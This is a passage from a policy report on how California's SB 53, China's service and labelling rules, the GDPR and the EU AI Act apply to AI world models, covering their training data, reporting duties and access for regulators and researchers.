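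A law that covers a company because of its language model gives reviewers little help in checking the company's world model. SB 53 requires Google to report on its frontier models, but no public information shows that Genie 4 is one. Google's safety documents for Gemini might cover Gemini's role in planning Genie scenes, but Google doesn't have to report in them how often a robot's arm passes through a table in Genie's output.

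The California law also focuses on catastrophes, such as an incident in which a frontier model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. If a simulator fails to reveal a fault in a delivery robot, the fault could lead to many separate accidents without any of them meeting that definition.

SB 53 has no exemption for open models. Google would have to publish a report on any world model it trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether it offered the model through an API or as a download.

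### China's rules for services and labels

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generated text, pictures, sound or video to the public in mainland China. They do not apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering such a service, such as a car maker with a private simulator. They do cover an app that lets people explore scenes made by LingBot-World, and its operator has to use lawfully obtained training data. If the app could influence public opinion, the operator also has to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm.

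Publishing weights for download is less clearly a service to the public, but anyone who builds a public app on them takes on the duties of a service provider. Chinese developers can therefore release world models with fewer duties than if they ran them for the public.

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, mention "virtual scenes", so they fit interactive world models better than most AI laws do. A service has to show a clear notice on the opening screen of a generated scene and may repeat it during the session. It also has to put a hidden label in the file's metadata. When people run an open model on their own computers, no service adds either label. The rules also require people to declare generated content they post online, but whether they do depends on their honesty and on how well the platform checks.

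### Recordings of homes, streets and hands

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data in training video regardless of how much compute a developer uses or whether it publishes the weights. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has examined world models specifically. In *Data-hungry World Models*, written for the CNIL's innovation lab, Chatellier (2026) points out that Yann LeCun recommends YouTube as a source because its videos are "easy to obtain" and "public". Public videos can still contain personal data, including images of children.

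Smart glasses record everyday tasks from the wearer's point of view, which is useful for training robots, but they also film whoever else is in the room. Chatellier adds that data about touch could be sensitive, and that developers have said little about how they would collect it. The GDPR requires developers to limit personal data to what they need, which conflicts with the habit of gathering as much video as possible and finding out later what helps.

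*Cosmos 3* reports that, besides the 41,300 hours of hand movements, NVIDIA trained the reasoner on dashcam videos of crashes, 1,000 internal surveillance clips and 2.2 million images from robot-assisted surgery. It also used 208,000 pictures of crowded scenes in which annotators had marked 5.6 million people. NVIDIA says it blurred identifying details in the crowd pictures. Someone filmed in one of the other sets would have to rely on NVIDIA to find out that they were included.

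A company can sometimes use personal data without asking each person, if it has a "legitimate interest". CADE's *France’s data watchdog issues AI guidance on legal basis and web scraping* describes the CNIL's three conditions. The purpose must be legitimate, the data must be necessary for it, and the effect on people must not outweigh the company's interest. A commercial purpose can be legitimate. Developers can strengthen their case by using synthetic data, such as NVIDIA's simulated forklift accidents, or by letting people opt out before training starts.

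The CNIL also considers whether the finished model contains personal data. Some models are anonymous, according to CNIL's *AI and GDPR*. For others, *CNIL’s Recommendations on AI and the GDPR* explains that it may be possible to tell whether a model has learned information about a person, even though nobody can look the person up directly in the weights.

Openness matters most here, because if an open model reproduces someone's kitchen, the developer can't correct the copies that others have downloaded. But the person could test a downloaded model with their own video without the company's help. The GDPR may also change, because a separate set of proposed amendments was still going through the EU's legislative process in July 2026, Addleshaw Goddard reports.

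### What regulators can see and researchers can't

| Law | What officials or auditors get | What an outside researcher gets |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documents and the power to test general-purpose models | A public summary of the training content |
| California, SB 53 | Incident reports and summaries of risks from models the company uses internally | Published safety frameworks and reports on new frontier models |
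| New York, RAISE Act | Incident reports | Published safety frameworks |
| Illinois, SB 315 | An annual independent audit from 2028 | No general right to repeat the audit |
| China's service and labelling rules | Explanations of training data and algorithms during inspections | Labels on generated content and, for users of a service, a right to complain |
| GDPR | The power to investigate how a company uses personal data | Rights over recordings of themselves, but not of other people |

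The difference is greatest under the AI Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test general-purpose models and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 92, the Commission can request access to a closed model through an API or by other technical means, including source code. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market, though this would not remove existing copies of an open model.

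Researchers may benefit indirectly, because the European Commission can appoint independent experts to test a model on its behalf. A university specialist could therefore examine Genie 4 without Google's invitation. But the Commission would decide which model to examine and why, and it has to protect the company's trade secrets. It also acknowledges that outside evaluators are still developing their methods and may use inconsistent ones at first. The lack of agreed tests for a world model's physics is likely to make that inconsistency worse.

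The training summary is the most useful thing researchers get directly from the Act, because the requirement covers both open and closed general-purpose models. A summary that named the main sources of Genie 4's training video would give researchers more information than Google has published so far, but it would not replace access to the footage.

Under the Act, companies and other organisations that build AI systems on a model have a formal right to complain about the model's developer. A university that offered a robot system based on Cosmos 3 could use this right if NVIDIA broke the rules. A university that only studied Cosmos 3 could send its findings to the AI Office but would not have the same right.
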